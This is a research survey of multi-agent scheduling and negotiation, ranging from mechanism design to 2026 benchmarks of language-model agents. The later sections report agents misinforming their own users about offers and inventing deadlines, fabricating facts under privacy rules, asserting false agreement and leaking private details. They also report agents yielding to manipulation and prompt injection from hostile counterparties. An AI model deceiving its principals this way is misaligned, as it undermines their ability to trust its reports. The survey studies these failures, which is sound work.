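M-DPOP makes lying unprofitable but gives agents no credit for discretion. Farhadi and Jennings (2021), in *A Faithful Mechanism for Incremental Multi-Agent Agreement Problems*, object that earlier faithful protocols treat people as indifferent to what others learn about them. In their own protocol, called DSM, an agent's payoff from a negotiation is

U = V − βZ − Σ θⱼLⱼ.

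V is the value of the agreed outcome, Z is the number of rounds and β is the burden of each round. Lⱼ is how much participant j has learned, and θⱼ is how much the agent's principal minds this. Leakage depends on what the principal wants each person to believe. For example, an employee may want the boss to think any time is fine, but hope that a colleague knows about the clash and will help move the meeting.

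Each round of DSM works as follows:

1. The agent that called the meeting, the initiator, offers several slots. The rules set a minimum and a maximum number.
2. The others score each slot from 0, for impossible, up to a top score for completely satisfactory. The lowest and highest scores are free. A score in between takes points of an artificial currency, and more of them the lower it is.
3. The initiator picks a slot or moves on to a new round. It can't return to slots it has passed over.
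4. If it picks one, it collects the points that the others spent on scoring and pays a reward to each person who gave the slot less than the top score. Lower scores earn larger rewards.

Suppose Ana's agent offers Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning, and the top score is 3. Ben's agent gives Tuesday a 3 for free and spends 2 points to give Monday a 1. Chloe's agent gives Monday a 3 and spends 1 point to give Tuesday a 2. DSM sets the rewards so that people expect to get back exactly what they spend. If both slots are equally likely to win, Ben should receive 4 points if Monday is chosen, and Chloe should receive 2 if Tuesday is chosen. Ana's agent collects 3 points either way and gives out the reward, so it loses 1 point by choosing Monday and gains 1 by choosing Tuesday. It will still pick Monday if the added convenience is worth more to Ana than the 2-point difference. The initiator therefore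 takes some account of the others' wishes, although DSM doesn't guarantee the slot with the lowest total.

Farhadi and Jennings prove that neither the initiator nor the other participants can gain by breaking the protocol's rules, and that nobody can expect to lose points over time. The protocol needs no bank, and it lets people accept a slot that isn't the best so that they reveal less. Initiators offer fewer slots per round when they care more about privacy and more when they are in a hurry.

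All of this assumes that failing to agree is infinitely bad for everyone. A score of 0 carries no penalty, so only the fear that no slot will be left keeps Ben from sending a false veto. Suppose the meeting is worth 10 points to him. If he reports honestly, he gets Monday afternoon, for a net gain of 6. If he sends a false veto, he gets Tuesday morning, for a net gain of 9, unless Tuesday turns out not to work, in which case he gets nothing. Lying therefore gives him a higher expected gain as long as he thinks the chance of Tuesday falling through is below one in three. This makes DSM better suited to a meeting that has to take place than to a dinner that the friends could put off.

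### How people answer scheduling polls

These mechanisms assume that people lie whenever lying benefits them. Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015), in *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, studied how people vote on Doodle, a website where each participant marks the times that suit them. If the friends used Doodle, Monday afternoon and Tuesday morning would each get three votes, and Ben could easily break the tie by leaving Monday afternoon unmarked even though he is free then.

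The researchers analyzed about 350,000 American polls from the summer of 2011. Most were open, so participants could see earlier answers and the names of those who gave them. About 7,400 were hidden. People marked 53% of the times as suitable in open polls but 39% in hidden ones.

The extra votes in open polls went to times that were very popular or very unpopular, but not to those in between. The researchers found this by comparing how the eleventh person voted, depending on how many of the first ten had marked a time. Among people who had marked a time that suited all ten others, 20% in open polls also marked one that suited only one of the ten, compared with 9% in hidden polls. For times that suited five of the ten, the figures were 51% in open polls and 66% in hidden ones.

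Zou, Meir and Parkes attribute this to two motives. People mark popular times to help the group, and they mark very unpopular times to look flexible, since those times are unlikely to win. In simulations, a model based on this explanation reproduced the pattern, while a standard model of strategic voting didn't. In *Doodle Poll Games*, Obraztsova, Polukarov and colleagues later studied the same behavior using game theory.

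The data don't show how often people lie, because nobody knows when the participants were free. Hidden polls may also have been used for different kinds of events than open polls, although the researchers assumed the two were similar. Still, the results suggest that people adjust their answers to how they will look to others. Visibility seems to make them more generous, but not always in ways that help, and an open poll also shows Ben exactly which time he has to block.

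### Whether language-model agents lie about their principals' costs

People who send an agent may feel less of this embarrassment, since the agent gives the answer and they may never see it. The agent can also quickly work out which veto would help. Scheduling tests don't yet provide good evidence on whether agents built on language models would use that ability.

The agents in CalBench are free to lie about their costs. Zou and colleagues at Stanford, who built the test, mainly report success, excess cost, the number of messages, fairness and privacy, and none of these measures compares the costs an agent reports with the costs on its calendar. Lying could even improve the privacy score, which is based on what each agent says it now believes about the others' calendars and counts only changes that bring those beliefs closer to the truth. If Ben's agent falsely vetoes Monday afternoon and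 the others believe it, the test records no leak for that slot.

The privacy tests with shopping and social agents don't measure misreporting, because keeping a budget or an illness secret is different from lying about it. Researchers could test misreporting directly by giving the same agent the same calendar many times, varying only how much its principal gains from a lie, and comparing the reported costs with the true ones, with and without an instruction to be honest. The test should also include a VCG version, in which lying brings no gain. If the agents exaggerated there too, the cause would be habit or poor reasoning rather than strategy, and payments would do little to stop it.

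### Proof, quotas and reputation

Most people will never pay VCG charges to have dinner with friends. They rely on meeting again to discourage lying. Suppose Ben's lie gains him 3 points, but Ana and Chloe find out and stop going out of their way for him, so he loses 1 point at every later meeting. The lie leaves him worse off overall if he expects more than three later meetings.

False vetoes are hard to detect. Suppose Ben is busy in a quarter of all slots, and his friends know this. Out of 20 proposed slots, he should veto about 5. If he were honest, he would veto 10 or more only about 1.4% of the time, so his friends would have good reason to be suspicious if he did. But he would honestly veto 7 or more 21% of the time, so two false vetoes on top of 5 real ones would hardly stand out.

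The friends could instead limit each person to five unexplained vetoes per 20 slots. If Ben uses one to save 3 points, he has one fewer for a morning when he can't come. Economists have shown that, as the number of decisions grows, quotas like this can come close to the best outcome without payments. The result requires that people's preferences vary independently from one decision to the next, and that the group knows how often each kind of preference occurs. A month of hospital visits would break the first condition, and Ben would run out of vetoes while he still needed them.

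An audit deters lying more directly. If the friends catch a lie with probability p and cancel its benefit, the penalty must exceed 3 × (1 − p)/p to deter Ben. With a 10% chance of detection, it must exceed 27 points, nine times what he hoped to gain. Such a penalty would be hard to defend if audits sometimes mistake an honest answer for a lie.

Audits work better for vetoes than for inconvenience scores, because there are records of an appointment but not of a dislike of Mondays. The friends could therefore ask for proof of vetoes and cap the scores. If nobody may report more than 5, Ben can raise the total for Monday afternoon only to 8, so the meeting stays in that slot. However, the cap also prevents people from reporting that a slot is terrible for them but not impossible.

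Proof also reduces privacy, although it need not reveal everything. Ben's calendar provider could certify that he had an entry for Monday morning before the invitation arrived, without disclosing what it was. This would stop him from inventing an appointment in response to the invitation, but not from filling his calendar with fake ones in advance.

Among strangers, agents could share records of how often each person refuses or cancels. These records are useful only if people can't start again under a new name, and M-DPOP has the same requirement. The records also leave out the reasons for refusals, so a father who collects his children at three every day would have much the same record as a colleague who blocks out every afternoon to avoid meetings.

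## How well language-model agents coordinate a shared schedule

In 2026, several research groups tested how well language-model assistants coordinate just by talking to each other. Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench measures what an agent achieves for its own user, while CalBench measures how well the whole group does.

### Five agents and five meetings

Each CalBench game has five agents, and each agent has a private calendar with sixteen slots. Five meetings arrive one after another, with three participants each. The software reserves a workable slot for every meeting before it fills the calendars with errands, so every game has a solution. Each meeting takes one round with four phases:

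1. The three participants send messages to find a slot. They can also contact the two agents who aren't invited.
2. An uninvited agent who received a message may move entries in its own calendar, such as an earlier meeting that is in the way.
3. Each participant submits its own calendar changes independently.
4. The software checks whether all three put the meeting in the same slot. If not, the meeting fails and the next one arrives.

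Zou and colleagues report four main scores:

- Success is the share of meetings that the agents schedule consistently.
- Excess cost is the cost of the agents' moves minus the lowest possible cost, which a solver computes from all the calendars.
- Fairness is the smallest cost any agent bears divided by the largest, so 1 is perfectly even.
- Leakage is a form of VPS, the measure of how far observers' beliefs move, applied to whether each slot is occupied.

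The solver receives all five meetings at the start, while the agents learn of them one at a time, so even agents that cooperate perfectly may have some excess cost. A meeting the agents fail to schedule can also make the excess look smaller, because nobody has to move anything for it. The fairness score drops to zero if one agent has nothing to move, however evenly the other four share the burden.

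### Mixed teams

Zou and colleagues tested seven models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3.6 Plus. The main experiment had ninety tasks and required different models to work together. Success rates across the seven models ranged from 77% to 93% when every move had the same cost, and from 77% to 84% when costs varied.

Those figures are for single meetings. An agent takes part in three of the five meetings on average, and only 57% of agents finished a game with all of their meetings scheduled. DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 62 of 90 games and GPT-5.4 Mini in 38.

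Teams of five copies of one model did much better than mixed teams in an earlier set of 72 games per model. Their success rates ranged from 92% to 100%, and the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro teams scheduled every meeting. In the mixed games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all its meetings 52 times out of 90, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 50 times.

The mixed games include entries that can't be moved, while most of the single-model games don't. But when Zou and colleagues added such entries to the single-model games, Gemini 3.1 Pro still scheduled at least 97% of meetings, although Llama 4 Maverick scheduled only 77% to 78%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower score in mixed teams is therefore probably due more to its partners than to these entries, since one participant's mistake is enough to make a meeting fail. Ana, Ben and Chloe may well use assistants that run on different models, so the mixed results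 are a better guide to what they can expect.

### When every conflict is "difficult"

The difference between good and bad schedules is clearest in the single-model games. The table gives the results with varied costs, where the penalty for moving an errand ranged from 1 to 1,000 points.

| Model | Success | Average excess cost | Messages per meeting | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 13 | 13.1 | 0.120 |
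| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% | 21 | 16.5 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 92% | 45 | 14.5 | 0.076 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 80 | 13.8 | 0.031 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 122 | 15.8 | 0.030 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 624 | 16.7 | 0.010 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97% | 1,159 | 12.1 | 0.003 |

All seven models usually found a slot, but some of those slots had extremely high costs. Sending more messages didn't mean lower costs. Llama 4 Maverick sent about as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash, but its excess cost was thirty times as high.

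The content of the messages mattered more. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to call a conflict "difficult" whether moving it cost 1 point or 1,000, so the other agents couldn't tell which conflicts to avoid. One of its games ended with a cost of 4,200 when 6 was possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave exact figures, and sent 712 of the 797 messages from all models that stated a cost as a number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also vague in its messages, but it kept track of its own high-cost errands in its private reasoning. It moved 37 errands that cost 100 points or more, compared with 102 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

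However, the instructions prohibited agents from sharing their cost functions and required them to describe difficulty only in words. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the best schedules partly by breaking this rule. GPT-5.4 Mini followed the instructions by not sharing numbers, although it could have used stronger words for its worst conflicts.

The mixed teams showed the same pattern. GPT-5.4 Mini proposed its own slots at least as often as the other models, but it mentioned its costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the audited messages, compared with 29.2% for the others. It also had the worst fairness score. Among agents that completed all their meetings, its excess cost averaged 6.0 points per meeting, compared with 0.3 to 1.6 for the other models. The audit's keyword rules found only about 63% of real mentions in a small hand-checked sample, but missed mentions are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

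Other work also suggests that the amount of talk matters less than whether the agents have the information they need. *Learning to Interrupt in Language-based Multi-agent Communication* (2026) let listening agents stop a speaker mid-message. When a Llama 70B model chose when to interrupt in a three-agent scheduling task, the agents generated more text (1,585 tokens instead of 1,228) because the model interrupted before it had heard enough. The success rate stayed at 42%. After the model was trained to predict which interruptions would help, the agents generated only 1,010 tokens and the success rate was 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The speakers were older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

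### Keeping quiet and sharing the burden

A group can't spare the person with the heaviest burden unless that person's agent reveals how heavy it is. Suppose Ana would lose 5 points on Tuesday morning but only 2 on Monday afternoon, when Ben would lose 4. If Ana's agent says only that Tuesday morning is difficult, and Ben's agent says the same about Monday afternoon, Chloe's agent can't tell which burden is heavier or that Monday would be easier for Ana. The agents could then settle on Tuesday morning without any of them reasoning badly.

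When costs varied, Zou and colleagues found that games with more leakage tended to have lower excess cost. They see this as the same trade-off between privacy and efficiency found in earlier scheduling protocols. None of their models had both low cost and low leakage.

The trade-off may be less strict than it looks. The leakage score counts only beliefs about whether a slot is occupied. Once Ana's agent has said she is busy on Tuesday morning, adding that moving the appointment would cost 5 points doesn't raise the score. Agents that share costs probably leak more because they also talk about more slots. An agent could try naming only two or three slots, with exact costs. This would still reveal information that the score doesn't count, since a very high cost suggests an important appointment and may prompt others to ask about it.

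Zou and colleagues tested such questions in a separate experiment, in which one agent kept asking why slots were blocked or costly. In 216 games, they counted 22 messages that revealed private descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent none, Gemini 3 Flash sent 12 out of 5,282 messages, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent 10 out of 4,346. One Gemini 3.1 Pro agent wrote that it wanted to avoid sharing private calendar details, then offered to move its errand and identified it as preparing a bankruptcy filing. The count relies on keywords and includes at least one false positive, a message in which the agent refused to share "private meeting details."

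The leaks were more often highly sensitive when costs varied (9 of 13, against 3 of 9 with uniform costs). Zou and colleagues suggest that agents tried harder to justify a high-cost slot. That is plausible, but 22 messages are too few to be sure. A questioner that adapted its approach might also have learned more.

Agents passed on other people's availability far more often than they revealed reasons. In 19% of all messages in the single-model games, an agent told another about a third agent's calendar. If Ben's agent tells Ana's that Ben can't make Monday morning, and Ana's agent tells Chloe's, the group saves a message. This is fairly harmless when all three are arranging the same meeting, because Chloe would need to know anyway. It is worse if Ana's agent tells someone who isn't invited.

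### The same calendars with fixed protocols

Zou and colleagues also ran conventional protocols on their tasks. IMAP, in which everyone sends a full list of costs to one participant, scheduled every meeting. The most private setting of DSM, which offers at most two slots at a time and stops early, scheduled fewer than half of them.

In the earlier games with varied costs, IMAP's average excess cost was 20 points, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it. A good negotiator can do better than IMAP because IMAP never moves an earlier meeting. SD-MAP, whose agents answer only yes or no, had an excess cost of 4,558 points, about four times that of GPT-5.4 Mini. A precise format therefore doesn't help much if it leaves out the costs.

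The protocols' leakage scores can't be compared directly with the models'. For a protocol, the researchers work out what each message implies, and a fully revealed slot adds 0.5. For models in the mixed games, they use the agents' reports of changed beliefs and count only changes toward the truth. The agents rate each change from −3 to 3, and the largest possible change counts as a whole slot. The researchers then subtract five slots per agent per game for information that scheduling requires.

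The models' own reports are also unreliable, since only 53% of the changes they reported went in the right direction. If an agent changed its beliefs at random, about half of the changes would count as leakage, so some of the measured leakage may be lucky guesses.

As a check, Zou and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read the messages as an outside judge. In ninety mixed-team games, it found 4,490 slots' worth of correct inferences, compared with 1,752 from the agents' reports. In ninety games with the private DSM setting, it found 328, compared with 864 by the protocol's own measure. The judge's figures put the models and the protocol on the same scale, and they suggest that the models' conversations revealed much more. However, the judge may not have fully understood the coded messages it read.

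All of these results assume that agents report their costs honestly.

### Working together under a privacy rule

CalBench agents mostly keep their costs and appointments private. *PAC-BENCH* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests a broader range of secrets in 100 scenarios, each with two agents that represent different owners. Each agent has private information and one rule about what it may not reveal. For example, a logistics company may need to choose a business partner without disclosing its existing contracts. The two agents have up to twenty turns to produce something together, such as a schedule or a table. A language model then judges whether they met the task's requirements and followed their rules.

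The table shows averages for each model when it started the conversation, with all four models as partners. The arrows compare results without and with the privacy rules.

| Starting agent | Average share of requirements met | Scenarios with every requirement met | Every requirement met and privacy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 93% → 90% | 82% → 71% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78% → 72% | 51% → 41% | 30% |
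| Llama 3.3 70B | 57% → 48% | 32% → 33% | 20% |
| Qwen3 32B | 70% → 66% | 39% → 46% | 19% |

With privacy rules, the average share of requirements met fell for all four starting models, but the share of fully completed tasks rose slightly for Llama and by 7 points for Qwen. These results only partly support Park and colleagues' conclusion that privacy rules substantially reduce performance. The last column is stronger evidence of difficulty, since even when GPT-5.1 started, the pair finished the task and kept both secrets only about half the time.

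The starting agent affected success more than its partner did. The combined success rate differed by 36 points between the best and worst starting models, averaged over partners, and by 18 points between the best and worst partners, averaged over starting models. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3 32B succeeded together 54% of the time when GPT-5.1 started and 30% when Qwen did.

Park and colleagues then told the second agent to propose a structure for the solution. Results got worse for GPT-5.1 and Claude, stayed the same for Llama and improved for Qwen, so the instruction didn't reliably shift the advantage. Speaking first had a different effect in CalBench, where the first agent to speak leaked more (4.7 slots' worth, against 3.8 for later speakers) but had almost the same excess cost. This may be because two companies designing a database need someone to organize the work, whereas agents choosing among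 sixteen slots already know what a solution looks like.

Park and colleagues describe three common failures:

- Early disclosure. Among 720 cases with the lowest possible privacy score, 75% of the first violations came within the first three turns.
- Overly vague statements. In 35 of 100 failed tasks that the researchers sampled, agents had removed necessary information, often replacing it with a marker such as "[REDACTED]."
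- Invented facts. In 41 of 100 failed tasks, an agent had changed the facts it was given, in response to the privacy rule.

If Ben's agent isn't allowed to mention the hospital, it could say that he is busy, refuse to discuss Monday, or make up a business trip. Making up a trip would mislead Ana and Ben's other friends, even though Ben gains nothing from it. A group that treats every false statement as strategic would misjudge such an agent.

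The rules may have encouraged some of the inventions. Of the 41 cases, 30 came from the half of the scenarios that prohibited repeating an exact private value, a rule that pushes agents to replace the value with something else. Agents need to know whether they may round a figure, give a range or leave it out.

Without privacy instructions in the prompt, the share of cases in which agents kept their secrets fell by 14 percentage points, but asking agents to reason step by step about privacy didn't raise that share. GPT-5.1's combined success rate fell to 8% when agents also had to use software tools to produce documents and spreadsheets. Many of those runs ended in technical errors, but excluding these raised the rate only to 11%.

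### One agent for all the participants

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a single agent serving everyone could schedule 216 meetings. In half of them, the participants stated their availability at the start. In the other half, some constraints emerged only when the agent asked or proposed a time. A meeting counted as a success if the final time suited every required attendee.

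Among 26 models, GLM-5.3 had the highest success rate, at 80%. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 73%, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol each reached 69%, and Llama 3 70B reached 23%. Hidden constraints made the task harder for most models. For example, GLM-5.3's success rate was 85% when participants disclosed everything at the start and 75% when they didn't.

Some agents stopped asking too soon. In one conversation, a participant named Rupert said he could come on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00 because of system maintenance. Llama 3 70B announced that everyone agreed on 10:30 and told Rupert that this time worked for him too.

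To test whether finding the slot was the main problem, Yang and colleagues kept the calendars and constraints the same but had a single organizer answer for all the participants. Success rates rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for the four models they tested (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-30B). GPT-5.2's rate rose from 63% to 94% when all constraints were available at the start. The models could evidently solve many of these scheduling problems but lost track of who had said what.

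This comparison simplifies the conversation in more than one way, since an organizer who reads from calendars also doesn't bargain or change position. In the main test, another language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the participants. When Yang and colleagues replaced it with GPT-4o-mini, success fell by 3 to 28 points for the three models they retested, so the absolute scores depend partly on how the simulated people behave.

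Newer models generally do better on this test. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6-Sol scored 54%, 60%, 64% and 69%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash scored 41%, 53% and 73%. The CalBench and PAC-Bench scores also come from older models, and their successors would probably score higher.

### Protocol, language and planning

Some failures occur because agents don't have to confirm what they agreed. In the single-model CalBench games, Zou and colleagues found 37 rounds in which agents seemed to agree but entered different slots, 21 of them from GPT-5.4 Mini teams. In another 74 cases, an agent moved an earlier meeting without coordinating with the other participants in that meeting. Better models make these mistakes less often, but there is little reason to rely on that. Two-phase commit is a simple check that would prevent both kinds of mistake if it covered every affected agent.

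When an agent describes an inconvenience vaguely or withholds details unnecessarily, it has the right information but doesn't convey it. Adding a fixed field for the level of inconvenience alongside an ordinary sentence would remove the ambiguity of "difficult" and let the principal set in advance how much detail the agent may give. Invented facts need a different remedy, such as having software check each factual statement against the calendar before the agent sends it.

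Planning failures include trying to move an immovable appointment, overlooking a participant's constraint, and committing before everyone has answered. Ordinary software can catch the first, and a list of who has confirmed which slot would catch many of the others. Choosing which earlier meeting to move is harder to reduce to a checklist. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lower excess cost than IMAP suggests that a capable model can help with that choice.

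## How well language-model agents defend their principal's interests

An agent can book every meeting and close every sale without doing much for the person it represents. Suppose Ana's agent accepts Tuesday morning when Ben's agent would also have agreed to Monday afternoon. The meeting goes into all three calendars and looks like a success, but Ana's inconvenience score is 5, and on Monday it would have been 2. A shopping agent can also close nearly every deal by paying whatever the seller asks, up to its principal's limit. To judge how well an agent represents someone, testers need to know what else the counterparty would have accepted.

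### Scoring the outcome and the process

Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench, published in May 2026, has two scores for this purpose. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent wins for its principal. If v is the value of an outcome to the principal, the score is

(v(agreed outcome) − v(counterparty's favorite)) / (v(principal's favorite) − v(counterparty's favorite)).

Both favorites must lie in the zone of possible agreement. Suppose both sides are free in three slots, worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to the principal. The counterparty ranks them in the opposite order. If they agree on the middle slot, the score is (0.6 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or 0.5. If a buyer would pay up to $100, a seller would accept $70 and they settle on $97, the buyer's agent scores 0.1.

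The score depends on where the outcome falls in the range, however narrow the range is. If the three slots were worth 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, an agent that accepted the last one would score 0, although its principal would hardly notice the difference.

An agent that accepts the first offer may still get a good outcome if the counterparty happens to make a good offer. The second score, due diligence, is meant to separate skill from luck. It compares each of the agent's decisions with what a fixed reference policy would have done in the same situation. That policy gathers the relevant information, opens with a position that favors its principal and concedes only after trying every better option. An agent that matches the policy in seven of ten decisions scores 0.7. The policy is sensible but inflexible, so an agent that concedes early to win goodwill would lose marks even if the tactic worked.

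### Booked meetings and bad bargains

In the calendar tasks, the agent manages one day of its user's calendar and knows how much the user values each slot. Another person's agent sends it a meeting request. At least three slots suit both sides, but the first request always conflicts with something already in the user's calendar. In the market tasks, the agent buys a single product, and the seller's first price is always above the user's limit. So the agent has to push back at least once in every task.

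Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each against a counterparty running Gemini 3 Flash. All four models completed nearly every task, but in the market their outcome scores were at or near zero, so the sellers kept almost all the value. The agents did better at scheduling, though their average score was still below 0.5.

In some runs, the researchers told the agents to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome. These instructions helped GPT-5.4 most, raising its outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling and 0.12 in the market, but had little effect on GPT-4.1.

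The researchers also sorted the tasks by whether each score was at least 0.5:

| | Due diligence below 0.5 | Due diligence 0.5 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome 0.5 or higher | Lucky | Robust |
| Outcome below 0.5 | Negligent | Ineffective |

GPT-4.1 was negligent in 95% of market tasks. The other three models were ineffective in roughly 90%, meaning they took most of the right steps but still got a poor price. In scheduling, the models were robust in more than half the tasks, with GPT-4.1 at 63% and Gemini 3 Flash at 90%. These figures look better than the average outcomes partly because an outcome of 0.5 is enough to count as good. A diligent agent that always settled for the middle of three evenly spaced slots would be rated robust every time.

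The same model could also behave very differently from one task to the next. In one conversation, GPT-4.1 proposed its user's favorite slot, refused a time that conflicted with another meeting, and held out for the second-best slot. In another, it started just as well but soon gave in. In a third, it accepted the first request without checking the calendar and double-booked its user.

### Hostile counterparties

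Microsoft also ran tests in which the counterparty tried to manipulate the agent. According to the test documentation, *Running benchmarks*, hand-written attacks can target the user's private information, the outcome or the agent's diligence. Other attacks, which the researchers call "whimsical," use strange, automatically generated tactics to imitate tricks that nobody has prepared for. Microsoft's project page reports that the agents were vulnerable to appeals to authority, claims that other people had already agreed, warnings about what they stood to lose, and prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model in a message.

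In scheduling, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused hostile requests with any regularity. The other three models usually kept negotiating, and their outcome scores fell substantially. Agents refused more often in the market, and those that did negotiate scored about as low as they had with ordinary sellers. Those scores were already near zero and could hardly fall further, so the similar results don't show that the agents resisted the manipulation.

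Microsoft suggests that hostile intent is harder to recognize in a social setting. That seems plausible, since buyers expect sellers to pressure them, while a pushy meeting request looks like normal office behavior.

### What a perfect score would mean

Because the counterparty in the calendar tasks has the opposite preferences, its outcome score would always be 1 minus the agent's. Two equally matched agents should therefore average about 0.5 each, however skilled they are. The same is true of a sale where the two sides negotiate only the price. An average a little below 0.5 in scheduling is a modest shortfall, while a score near zero in the market is a serious one.

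The outcome score also falls with every concession, however much it helps someone else. Suppose Tuesday morning were only 1 point worse for Ana than Monday afternoon but 10 points better for Ben. Most friends would agree to Tuesday, but Ana's agent would score 0 for doing so and 1 for insisting on Monday. If developers trained agents to maximize this score, the agents would learn to refuse such favors.

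Microsoft acknowledges that pushing too hard can damage a relationship, for example with a senior executive, and that its tasks leave out meetings with more than two parties. All the scenarios are in English and reflect American business customs.

### Training an agent to hold out

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same company, attributes the weak bargaining to training that makes general assistants open, agreeable and eager to reach consensus. These qualities are good in a conversation with the user, but they lead an agent to reveal too much and concede too early when the other side wants something different.

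To see whether training could correct this, the researchers rewarded a small model with 4 billion parameters for good results in six kinds of negotiation, including Microsoft's calendar and market tasks. A buyer has to open below its target price to have room to concede and still meet the target. Training raised the share of the model's opening offers as a buyer that were below its target from 3% to 78%.

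A single model trained for all six tasks averaged 0.627, compared with 0.625 for GPT-4.1, 0.619 for GPT-5.1 and 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The differences are tiny, and GPT-4.1 is a low standard, given how it did in Microsoft's market. It matters more that the newer GPT models did no better than the older one. Models apparently don't get better at holding out automatically as they become more capable, but even a small model can learn to do it. The trained model's skill carried over mainly to games with a similar structure, so an agent that has learned to haggle won't necessarily hold out for a better meeting time.

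### When the principal stays involved

An agent may also bargain harder if its principal can take part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games (*Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, 2026). Some agents received only a written description of the user's preferences. Others could consult a user, played by another language model, who also had to approve the final deal.

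Agents with a user to consult earned 13.7% more on average than agents without one. When the user talked with the agent at the start and then sent only neutral replies, such as "I'll leave it to you," the gain was about half as large. When the user sent only neutral replies throughout, there was no gain.

The largest gains came in games where the two sides divide a fixed amount. Payouts rose by 36% in a simple sale and by 26% when two players split $100. They didn't change significantly in two games where both players can benefit by trading items they value differently. Because only one side had a user present, much of the gain probably came at the other side's expense, and it might largely disappear if both sides had attentive users.

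Agents in contact with their users also misinformed them or put unjustified pressure on them in 14.3% of games. One agent told its user that an offer was $52 when it was $48. Another said it would finalize the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. With user contact, misconduct toward counterparties roughly doubled, even when the user sent only neutral messages.

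Pan and colleagues found no link between this misconduct and the payouts, so a user can't assume that an agent that got a good deal was honest about it. An assistant could at least show the counterparty's actual offers next to the agent's summary.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees, each with a budget of $100, about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack, without any help from the employees.

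Anthropic ran four parallel copies of the market. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Participants learned only after the final survey that one of the all-Opus markets was the real one, where they would have to hand over the goods. The agents in that market made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

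Random assignment makes it possible to estimate what the stronger model was worth to the same people with the same belongings. The last row shows the effect of telling a buyer's agent to bargain aggressively:

| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person, with Opus instead of Haiku | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling an item, with Opus instead of Haiku | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
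| Price of the same item when Opus sells | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when Opus buys | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Price paid by aggressive buyers | $0.56 higher | 0.778 |

A difference of about $2.50 is a fifth of the $12 median price, or an eighth of the $20.05 average. Some individual differences were much larger. A broken folding bike sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did, with the same buyer and seller both times. Anthropic notes that the estimates may exaggerate the models' bargaining skill if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals, though the bike's owner benefits either way.

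As in Project Swap, the choice of model seemed to matter more than the instructions. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, which explained nearly all of the difference. The evidence on buyers is too uncertain to settle the question, since aggressive instructions could have saved them about $3 per item, more than the stronger model did. "Lowball at first" is also a different kind of instruction from Microsoft's, which specified what agents should check and aim for.

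Participants rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 meaning fair to both. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. In the mixed markets, 28 people had an Opus agent once and a Haiku agent once. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had represented them, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results.

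These figures are weak evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, though the conclusion may be right. Most of the 28 did prefer the Opus results, and with so few people, the split would have had to be at least 20 to 8 to be statistically significant. The average fairness rating could also hide a real difference. If 1 meant unfair to the seller and 7 unfair to the buyer, ratings would move toward 7 when an Opus agent sold at a high price and toward 1 when it bought at a low one, and the average would stay near 4.

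Even so, most people would have trouble noticing that their agent had got them a worse deal. The participants could compare the results of all four markets, but ordinarily the seller who got $38 for the bike would never find out that another agent could have got $65.

### When one side has the better agent

Simulations in *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also suggest that people with weaker agents are at a disadvantage whether they are buying or selling.

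Weak agents can accept deals that are worse than no deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, at least one side lost money in 22.4% of the deals made by the weakest group of models. That share fell to 16.5% when the researchers removed the penalty for delay. The rate was 0.6% or lower for mid-tier models and zero for the most capable ones.

Loss-making deals should therefore become rarer as cheap models improve, and an ordinary program can already block them by comparing each offer with the principal's limit. This check wouldn't have helped the bike's owner, because if the owner's minimum had been $30, both $38 and $65 would have passed it.

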